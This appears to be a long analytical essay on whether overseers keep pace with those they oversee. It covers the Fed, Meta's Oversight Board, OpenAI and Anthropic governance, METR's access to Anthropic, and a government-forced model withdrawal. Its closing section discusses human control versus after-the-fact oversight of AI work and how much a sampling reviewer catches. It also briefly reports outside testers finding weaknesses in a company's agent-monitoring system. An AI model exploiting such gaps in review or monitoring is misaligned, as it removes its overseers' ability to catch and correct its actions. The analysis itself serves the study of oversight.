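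Choosing the chair is a more ordinary way to influence policy. Trump's choice, Kevin Warsh, became Fed chair in May 2026. In July the committee left rates unchanged, and three members dissented in favor of an increase. The Reuters article *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (Burns, 2026) reports that no chair since the 1970s had met so much opposition so early. In September the committee voted unanimously for a quarter-point increase, the first in three years. *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates* (Mueller, 2026) describes this as a break with the president.

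In October, six days before the midterm elections, the committee voted 10 to 2 to leave rates alone. Consumer prices had risen 3.7 percent over the previous year, and Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted another increase. A committee nervous about the election might have waited, but so might one that had just raised rates and wanted to see the effect, which was roughly Warsh's explanation. The September increase is harder to explain by White House pressure. So far, neither the attempt to remove Cook nor the change of chair has visibly given the president the rates he wanted.

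### Capture, expertise or leadership?

The staff's influence looks mostly like expertise. Capture would require a lasting shift toward the staff's own interest, and none of these studies identifies one. Members have departed from the staff's forecasts, asked for rates that weren't among the options offered and disagreed with the staff about risks. The greater danger is that both groups make the same mistake. In Franses and colleagues' charts, the two groups' forecasts are close to each other and often some way from what happened, so a member who compared them would have felt reassured when both were wrong.

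The chair's influence looks more like leadership, but it could become capture. Chairs are doing their job when they persuade colleagues or find a proposal most of them can accept. If they instead make members afraid to dissent, the committee loses information it would want. The transcripts up to 1990 are consistent with either kind of influence.

The events of 2026 are also hard to interpret. Howes and colleagues had predicted that departing chairs would face more dissent because they have less time to punish dissenters. Four members dissented at Jerome Powell's last scheduled meeting as chair, in April, one because he wanted a cut and three because they objected to a hint that cuts were coming. That fits the prediction, but Warsh then faced three dissents in July with nearly his whole term ahead of him. Disagreement about inflation could explain the dissents at both meetings.

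The July dissenters wanted higher rates and lost, but seven weeks later the whole committee voted for an increase. Either the dissenters helped persuade the chair, or new data persuaded the other members, or Warsh already wanted an increase and was waiting for a majority. Outsiders won't be able to see who changed their mind until the Federal Reserve publishes the meeting transcripts, which it does after about five years.

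## What has Meta's Oversight Board been able to change?

The rulings of Meta's Oversight Board bind the company only on particular posts, whereas the Federal Open Market Committee sets the interest rate itself. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, and the Board took its first cases in October 2020. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company had accepted that executives shouldn't make consequential decisions about speech on their own.

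Meta pays for the Board through a trust. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), Meta appoints the trustees and can't take back money it has already given, but it decides how much to give next. According to the Oversight Board's charter (2023), Meta picked the first co-chairs, and together they chose the other original members. The Board now votes on new members, whom the trustees formally appoint. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content.

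Users can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases. A committee of Board members chooses which cases to hear, normally within 90 days, and a panel of five then aims to decide each one within another 90. Meta has seven days to carry out the ruling, unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it applies the ruling to them only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity to do so.

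The panel can add recommendations about Meta's policies. Meta must respond to these publicly within 60 days but can refuse them. The Board can also request more information about a case, but Meta may decline if it decides the Board doesn't reasonably need the information, or if it has legal, privacy or safety concerns.

### A few dozen decisions a year

The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*. That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. In 31 of the 65 cases, Meta admitted its mistake after the Board picked the case but before it ruled, so selection alone was enough to get Meta to review its decision.

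In a 2022 opinion, the Board reported that Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. At that rate, Meta makes as many decisions in less than a tenth of a second as the Board makes in a year. Automated systems make many of Meta's decisions, according to the Board's *Strategic Priorities*.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the share of content the company wrongly removes at under 0.1 percent, out of hundreds of billions of pieces a quarter. At that rate, Meta could still wrongly remove almost 100 million of every 100 billion pieces.

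Even if the Board had worked 100 times as fast in 2024, it could have decided only 6,500 cases, just over 1 percent of that year's appeals. To affect most users, the Board has to get Meta to change its policies and systems.

### What counts as implemented

Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The Board's annual report, which covers 317 recommendations, says that 74 percent are implemented, in progress or work that Meta says it already does. It also gives a breakdown:

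| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, but has published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

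The rows add up to 315 rather than 317, and the first four come to 77 percent rather than 74, so the headline figure is approximate. More importantly, published evidence supports only the first two rows, or about a third of the recommendations. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reported, without making this distinction, that Meta had implemented about 75 percent of the recommendations.

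Meta's own figure is even more generous. Meta says it has committed to implementing 80 percent of the 326 recommendations or to exploring whether it can. Exploring can end in refusal, as it did for 12 recommendations in the Board's breakdown.

The Board's staff decide how to classify each recommendation, but they depend on Meta for most of the evidence. Sometimes Meta closes a recommendation without meeting the Board's test. For example, Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track posts, with its own Content Library. The Board wanted former CrowdTangle users to get access within three weeks of applying, and asked for a list of those users and evidence that at least 75 percent had received access on time. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, and instead described its new application portal. It marked the recommendation "complete", although it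 had implemented it only in part.

The Board also asked for a survey showing that at least 75 percent of researchers could reasonably carry on their work with the new tool. Meta cited user feedback and a log of product updates, and closed that recommendation too. The Board can classify the recommendations differently in its own count, but Meta says it will provide no further updates on either recommendation.

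Even a fully verified percentage would be a poor measure of importance, because each recommendation counts equally. Aligning a rule's public wording with the instructions moderators already follow counts as much as ending a ban that affects millions of people. The Board could also raise the percentage by making less demanding recommendations.

Some of the changes do matter. Users who break certain rules for the first time can now complete a short educational exercise instead of getting a strike, a penalty that can lead to restrictions on their account. The Board recommended this in its first policy advisory opinion. In the three months from January 2025, nearly 3 million people started the exercise and more than 80 percent finished it, so roughly 2.4 million avoided a strike. These numbers don't measure whether the exercise made anyone behave better.

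Meta also relaxed its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", after the Board objected. It had been removing more content over this word than over any other, because it treated the word as praise when people applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. The Board's data team then found that daily posts containing the word rose 19.5 percent among posts with more than 50,000 views. But the team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, and the war in Lebanon escalated sharply between those periods, which alone could have led more people to write about martyrs.

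### Cross-check

The Board's clearest difficulty getting information from Meta involved cross-check, a programme that gives selected accounts extra review before Meta removes their posts. In January 2021 Facebook asked the Board to review its suspension of Donald Trump and to advise on how it should treat political leaders generally. Facebook didn't mention cross-check until the Board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process. It later said it used the programme for only a small number of decisions.

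In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The following month, the Board said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme. Facebook conceded that describing cross-check as applying to "a small number of decisions" could seem misleading, and asked the Board for an opinion on the programme.

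The Board published that opinion in December 2022, with much better access to internal information. Meta had described cross-check as a way to protect human rights by preventing mistakes, but the Board concluded that the company had designed it more directly to serve its business. Protected users' posts could stay up while awaiting review, which took more than five days on average. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations at least in part, but wouldn't publicly label the protected accounts.

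Cross-check shows that the Board can be effective once it knows what to ask about. But it learned how large the programme was from a leak to a newspaper, and its formal powers would not have guaranteed that it found out. The Board also influenced a very prominent decision, Facebook's suspension of Trump. In May 2021 it upheld the suspension but objected to the lack of an end date, and Facebook then set the length at two years.

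### Fact-checking and Community Notes

In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. In the United States, it also replaced professional fact-checkers with Community Notes, which publishes users' notes on posts if enough people who usually disagree rate them as helpful. Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks* reports that Meta did not consult the Board about these changes.

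In April 2025, the Board criticised the change as hasty. In a decision about posts supporting riots in the UK, it recommended that Meta keep comparing Community Notes with fact-checking for speed, accuracy and volume, and publish the results. At the end of the year, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible.

Meta did ask for advice in November 2025, but on a much narrower question. It wanted to know which factors should lead it to exclude a country when expanding Community Notes abroad, and how to weigh them. Meta set the agenda by choosing the question, and it did not ask whether the programme worked or whether it should keep fact-checking.

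Meta also controlled most of the data. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, explains that the Board received only high-level figures, in confidence, so it relied largely on research about the similar system on X. One study found that X had never shown users an accurate note on 74 percent of the misleading posts for which somebody had proposed one.

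The Board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion. It advised Meta to leave out countries with repressive governments, at least at first, as well as countries in crisis and those with a history of large disinformation networks. It also asked Meta to report every six months on its criteria and how it had applied them to each country. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* says the company is implementing this "in part" and intends to update the Board.

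In September 2026 Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. It said it wanted the notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta had earlier told the Board that notes and fact-checking served different purposes. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) replied that some of the countries had the risks they had warned about, and that they had not received the first report on Meta's criteria. They urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checkers, whose work the notes often cite.

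The co-chairs credited Meta with following their advice to test carefully before a wider launch. But Meta had already told the Board that it planned to test the programme in each market, so it is hard to say how much the advice changed.

Meta's public figures also don't establish whether the programme works. Meta reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes in the US after a year and a half. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is about 0.036 notes per contributor. The ratio may be low because many people signed up and did very little, and because the system is meant to reject most proposed notes. These figures don't show whether the notes reach people in time.

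### Accounts, elections and ranking

Until 2026 the Board had never reviewed a decision to permanently disable a user's account. Meta referred the first such case, which involved an Instagram account that had more than 70,000 followers and had posted threats against a journalist. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board agreed with the ban but criticised Meta for acting too slowly. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

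The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, many from people who said they had lost their own accounts without a proper explanation or a working appeal. The case was a pilot that Meta chose, and the Board still can't hear these people's appeals.

Meta's handling of elections has been another long-running complaint. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board called on Meta to develop a way to measure how well its election work performed and to share the results. On October 20, 2026, the Board's co-chairs said that Meta still had no public metrics for this (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta publishes counts of removed accounts and stored advertisements, which measure its moderators' activity but not their accuracy.

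Two recent mistakes had prompted the statement. Meta had acted against the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections, and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during his country's election. The co-chairs asked why cross-check, which they had criticised four years earlier for protecting Meta's business, had not covered No Kings.

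The Board has no power to give orders about ranking and recommendation, which largely determine what people see. Its charter lets it order Meta to allow or remove content and to uphold or reverse certain labels, and gives it no powers beyond those listed. *The Oversight Board's Dormant Power to Review Facebook's Algorithms* reports that a Facebook spokesperson said ranking algorithms were outside the scope of appeals, but argues that the Board has an unused power to review them. But when the Board asked about the algorithms' role in spreading Trump's posts, Facebook declined to answer, which made it hard for the Board to judge whether milder measures might have worked earlier.

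The Board can still give advice on the subject. In the 2026 account case, it recommended that Meta review how its design choices encourage behaviour that its rules forbid. Meta can ignore this recommendation, as it can any other.

### The European alternative

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes nearly the opposite approach. Since February 2024, users in the EU have been able to take a dispute to any suitable out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified. These bodies can hear complaints about suspended accounts and about posts that a platform has removed or made less visible. The platform has to engage in good faith. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins.

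However, the platform doesn't have to obey the bodies' decisions. A European user is therefore more likely to get a hearing from them than from the Board, but has a weaker remedy after winning. The bodies may also be biased toward users, since they compete for complaints and may attract more by siding with them. One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, started with money from the Oversight Board's trust.

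The dispute bodies deal with individual complaints, and the Act gives regulators the job of supervising ranking systems as a whole. The Board has no powers comparable to those of the European Commission, which can demand information from the largest platforms about how their recommendation systems work and fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

### Is the Board captured?

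Meta and the Board both argue that the model works. Turner calls it "industry-leading" and says it helps Meta with some of its hardest decisions. Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, argues in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that continuous review keeps human judgement involved as moderation becomes more automated. Carozza adds that other companies have not yet accepted this level of independent scrutiny. Some outsiders agree, and an article in Just Security describes the Board as a meaningful check on platform power.

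Critics mostly object that the Board is too small and too weak. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights said moderation had got worse since the Board was created, according to the newspaper Dawn. He thought effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster, with the power to change how the platforms work. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* also raises concerns about the small number of cases and adds that the Board's survival probably depends on Meta's money.

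The Board's record so far suggests narrow powers rather than capture by Meta. Capture would mean that the Board's own decisions had moved toward Meta's interest. But on the January 2025 overhaul, Community Notes and elections, the Board publicly told Meta things the company presumably didn't want to hear. Meta went ahead because nothing required it to stop. If the Board rejects a general policy, or says nothing, Meta's decision stands. Even a fully independent Board with unlimited time would face this problem. The Board can't give itself stronger powers, because any amendment to its charter needs Meta's agreement.

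The Community Notes opinion comes closest to capture through information. With detailed American data, the Board might have opposed the expansion instead of taking no position. But it said openly what was missing and asked Meta to publish more, so it had at least noticed the gap. It had less chance of noticing what was missing about cross-check before the leak.

Money is the more likely route to capture in future. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the Board has received more than $280 million from Meta. In May 2026 Meta promised enough to fund it through 2028. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Meta cut the budget significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. The same sources said that Meta was referring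 fewer cases and policy questions. The Board also wants to advise AI companies, but this would require changes to its legal documents, and Meta has not moved forward with the idea.

A Board worried about its next grant could avoid awkward cases and still rule honestly on the ones it takes. Outsiders would struggle to notice because its discussions are private. The trust protects the money the Board already has, but the Board could still worry about its funding in 2029. The co-chairs were still criticising Meta in October 2026, the year of the reported cuts, so any such effect is not yet obvious. Comparing the cases the Board selects over the next two years with the appeals it turns down would be a better test.

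## Who checks the AI companies, and what can they see?

Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, which can't dismiss anyone at Meta, OpenAI's board could dismiss the company's chief executive. On November 17, 2023, it removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. He got his job back five days later, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI when its directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. The directors owed their loyalty to a mission of making AI benefit humanity, and they had the formal authority to fire him. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. If the directors had stuck to their decision, they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no employees.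 In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the employees and Microsoft controlled the reversion point and made it unacceptable.

The directors also seem to have known little about what the company was doing. Helen Toner, one of those who left, said on The TED AI Show in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

It is less clear that the reversal harmed the mission. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety, and found that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full findings, which went to directors who had their seats because Altman had won his dispute with the old board.

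In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the plan, said the Foundation's safety committee could halt a model's release. The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings and receives its safety information.

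The Foundation may find it easier to halt a release than to fire Altman, because a delayed product gives employees much less reason to revolt. But the Foundation isn't very independent of the company it controls. When the new structure began, every Foundation director except the safety committee's chair also sat on the company's board.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets a trust choose most of its directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this status only permits directors to consider the public and leaves them accountable only to shareholders. The company created the trust, originally with five trustees, to add some accountability beyond shareholders.

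Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public share sale, describes who controls the company. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A separate company that belongs to the seven co-founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Investors who bought shares in the November public sale, or in a private sale alongside it, therefore got a financial stake but very little control. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales.

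*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Their influence therefore comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. In April 2026 they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Outsiders can see appointments but not private advice or whether anyone followed it.

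The trustees presumably get most of their information about Anthropic's models from Anthropic. The original terms entitled them to notice of actions that could significantly change the company. In the 2024 version of its safety policy, the company also promised to tell the board and the Trust about its main decisions on a model's risks before going ahead. Advance notice is useful, but it doesn't give the trustees an independent way to check the evidence behind a decision.

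People have also long disputed whether the Trust could survive a serious fight. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, under terms that Anthropic had not published. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the company's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, said that the required majority of stockholders would grow over time and described the Trust as a modest experiment.

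Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing for Anthropic's share sale to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. They would apparently have a legal way to do this, whereas a similar alliance at OpenAI in 2023 had to threaten to quit. The Trust is better protected against founders whose own staff disagree with them, and it should gain power as founders leave.

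### What METR saw at Anthropic

A trustee or director who wants a second opinion on the company's models could look to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's staff worked on the estimate from August 12 to October 29, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on computing power, staff numbers and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, but the access still exceeded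 METR's expectations.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is that a score combining many benchmarks rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

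Readers can't check how the team got from that wide range to its conclusion, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so, and whether important findings depended on the missing information. It published its highest-level conclusions freely.

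Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, Brinsa notes, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

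The reason is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to competitors, and anyone worried about the pace of AI would rather competitors didn't have it. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing facts could give the same reason, and nobody outside could tell the difference. METR is allowed to describe the gaps, so readers at least know where they are trusting METR.

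### Just under a factor of two

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa reports. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was only slightly below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

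That is 1.5 percent below 2, and changing the method can move estimates in this field from 1.1 to 2.9. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible as a central estimate, but most readers would have thought the company was further from 2 than it was. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold looked crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

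Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's criticism may have prompted the change, although Anthropic could have made it anyway because of its forecasts.

The review arrived about 16 weeks after mid-July. If Anthropic really was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in about 32 weeks. So when a company speeds up, its overseers can fall further behind even if their work takes no longer than before.

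### Can a guest be independent?

METR needs the company's permission to see anything, which gives the company a way to influence it. A company might not give access again to an evaluator that embarrasses it. METR doesn't take payment for this work and relies on donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It announced about $71 million in new funding commitments in August 2026. So it is in a stronger financial position than Meta's Oversight Board, but it still depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models.

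METR has so far kept its access to Anthropic despite criticizing the company. METR (2025) judged that the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report were justified on balance. In May 2026, METR (2026) was much harsher, arguing that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and vague to reveal much about the overall risk. Three months later, METR began its most detailed investigation of the company yet.

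The terms have also improved. Anthropic could veto publication of a review that METR published on October 20. Anthropic made no redactions and the evaluators changed no conclusions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But the evaluators had seen only the internal version of the company's report, so they were mostly judging whether its argument was coherent.

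Under a newer arrangement, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Working there should help them notice problems that nobody thought to put in a report. It could also lead to the cultural capture that Kwak described, if the evaluators start to see the company's staff as colleagues.

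This record comes from one company that chose to let METR in. It says little about companies that don't.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

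The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. To judge who was right, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and whether the company had given them a permitted way to share it.

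The dismissals could reduce what overseers learn even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who gets an awkward question from an evaluator now has a reason to say less, or to ask a lawyer first. OpenAI didn't cut METR off. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week test of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in the system. But formal projects like this can continue even as employees and evaluators talk less informally.

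### When the government forced a withdrawal

Governments can check AI companies without the companies' consent. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licence requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis that Lawfare published in October 2026, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

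This case suggests that slow institutions can sometimes control fast companies. Legislatures take years to pass laws, yet a government department took a leading company's best products off the market. It could do so partly because it didn't need to write a new rule. US export control law exempts such decisions from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments, and from most of the ordinary grounds for a court challenge. In Wagner, Barnes and Peters's study, these procedures gave industry a lot of influence over air pollution rules.

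The withdrawal also meant that delay hurt Anthropic instead of helping it. A model normally stays available unless the government manages to act against it, but these two stayed unavailable for nearly three weeks, until the government was satisfied.

The order against one firm is evidence that AI companies don't simply control the administration. According to Chan and Huamani, the administration had encouraged those companies to police themselves on safety, so its general approach had suited them fairly well. Stigler's theory could explain the firm's defeat if that defeat helped its rivals, but nobody has shown that rivals were behind the order.

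The government's forceful action doesn't show that it was well informed. A department might have ordered the withdrawal because it had good evidence of danger, because it had misunderstood the models, or because it wanted to make an example of Anthropic. The administration could help outsiders judge which explanation is right by publishing how it tests models and what they have to pass. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

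Some secrecy makes sense, since publishing a test for dangerous capabilities may help somebody cheat on it or misuse the model. But it also makes it harder for Congress to see whether the department is doing its job, and it gives companies a reason to negotiate with officials in private, where rivals and safety groups can't answer their arguments.

### Who shapes the rules?

Most of the AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that industry influences policy through agenda-setting, but most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried that capture could lead to weak rules or none at all. They were less concerned about the classic danger, in which established companies welcome strict rules that keep out competitors. In ten of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned influence through academic research, which companies can shape by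 funding it.

The interviews took place in January and February 2024, so they don't cover the events of 2026. The researchers showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which probably prompted some of the answers. They approached nobody who was working for a company that develops general-purpose models, although company lobbyists speaking anonymously might have been the best-informed sources. The counts therefore indicate where experts see influence, but not how much any channel changed a policy.

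Tran and colleagues examined one channel directly by collecting public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They dropped attachments shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited. In a test sample, it missed 10 to 19 percent of the citations, depending on their format.

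Businesses filed the most comments, 709. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university comment of the same length and about nine for one from a civil society group. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters, from several kinds of organisation, made more than half of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

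This is useful evidence that companies don't always bury officials in technical material, but it isn't a very direct test of Wagner's theory. She worried about the volume of submissions, and comparing comments of equal length removes much of the difference in volume. Many of the proposals in the sample also led to reports or guidance rather than binding rules, so officials had less reason to fear a lawsuit if they ignored a long comment.

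Counting businesses separately from trade associations may also understate what industry supplies. The associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may write informal comments and leave the legal case to their associations. The study does not cover private meetings, lobbying or campaign money, and citing a source doesn't mean an official found it persuasive.

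### Anthropic's draft bill

A company can have more influence by writing the first draft of a law than by commenting on somebody else's. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already under discussion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not have required organisations that evaluate models to have a licence. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

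The draft's most important provision may be that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials were unsure or ran out of time, the model would have stayed available. Much of the evidence they needed would have been inside the company, and METR's experience suggests how hard it can be to make such evidence public. Compared with the June withdrawal, the draft would have moved the burden of delay from the company back to the government.

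The argument for such a rule is reasonable. A government that can remove any model without giving a reason could punish a company for its politics, and a court would make that harder. Anthropic had also just experienced the alternative. But Anthropic clearly has an interest in the outcome, and a legislator with too few technical staff might adopt the draft's default without noticing how much it matters.

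The draft was still only an attempt at influence. Anthropic did not control what Congress could vote on, since members already had another bill and could amend either one. The leak also let critics object to the draft before it could pass, and Anthropic changed its position in response.

### Has anyone proved capture?

None of these cases meets Carpenter's standard, which requires evidence of what the public interest demanded, of a shift away from it, and of industry's intent and responsibility. OpenAI's board in 2023 comes closest. The directors reversed their decision to fire Altman after employees and an investor deliberately pressured them, and the board's membership changed as a result. But there is no good evidence that keeping Altman out would have served the mission better. The directors never publicly made a detailed case for it at the time, and the only formal review came from their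 successors.

Anthropic's August report fails as an example of capture for a different reason. METR showed that the public wording gave a rosier impression than the private wording, but nobody has shown that a regulator or trustee decided anything differently because of it. The case would be much stronger if a trustee relied on the public version. The OpenAI dismissals may have discouraged people from informing overseers, but no overseer's decision has visibly changed. In June the government acted against a company's interest, which is nearly the opposite of what would show that the company had captured it.

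The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so a broad claim that companies have captured "AI policy" will probably never satisfy the first part of the standard. A narrower claim about preventing harm, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, could satisfy it. For example, someone could ask whether a particular overseer would have delayed a particular model if it had seen the company's full risk data.

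The public can't currently answer that question for most models. Companies hold the risk data, the administration won't describe its tests, and METR can publish only part of what it sees. The lack of a proven case is therefore less reassuring than it would be in air pollution or patents, where researchers could work through thousands of public records.

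## Can people check AI work as fast as it is produced?

An AI company's employees can see records that outsiders can't. But when AI systems do most of the work, even full access doesn't help reviewers much, because they only have time to check a small part of what the systems produce.

It matters whether people check AI work before or after the system acts. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish *control*, which prevents failures before or while a system acts, from *oversight*, which mostly means setting policy or examining what has already happened. A bank exercises control when it holds every large transfer until a clerk approves it, and oversight when it reviews last month's transfers. Oversight may be enough if the bank can still reverse a fraudulent transfer, but a later review can't undo the leak of a secret.

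People can control an AI's work by reviewing every action, provided they can stop the bad ones. If they review only a sample, they control just the actions they read, although what they learn may prevent later failures.

Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can usefully review AI-written changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often don't know what a change will do. That seems too pessimistic about small changes, and developers have relied on code review for years. But when reviewers can't tell what a change will do, their approval can give little assurance, even if they had time to read the code.

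### What one reviewer can cover

Suppose a reviewer can read 50 items a day and picks them at random. The chance of reading at least one bad item depends on how many items there are and how many of them are bad:

| Items produced | Share read | If 1 is bad | If 5 are bad | If 50 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |
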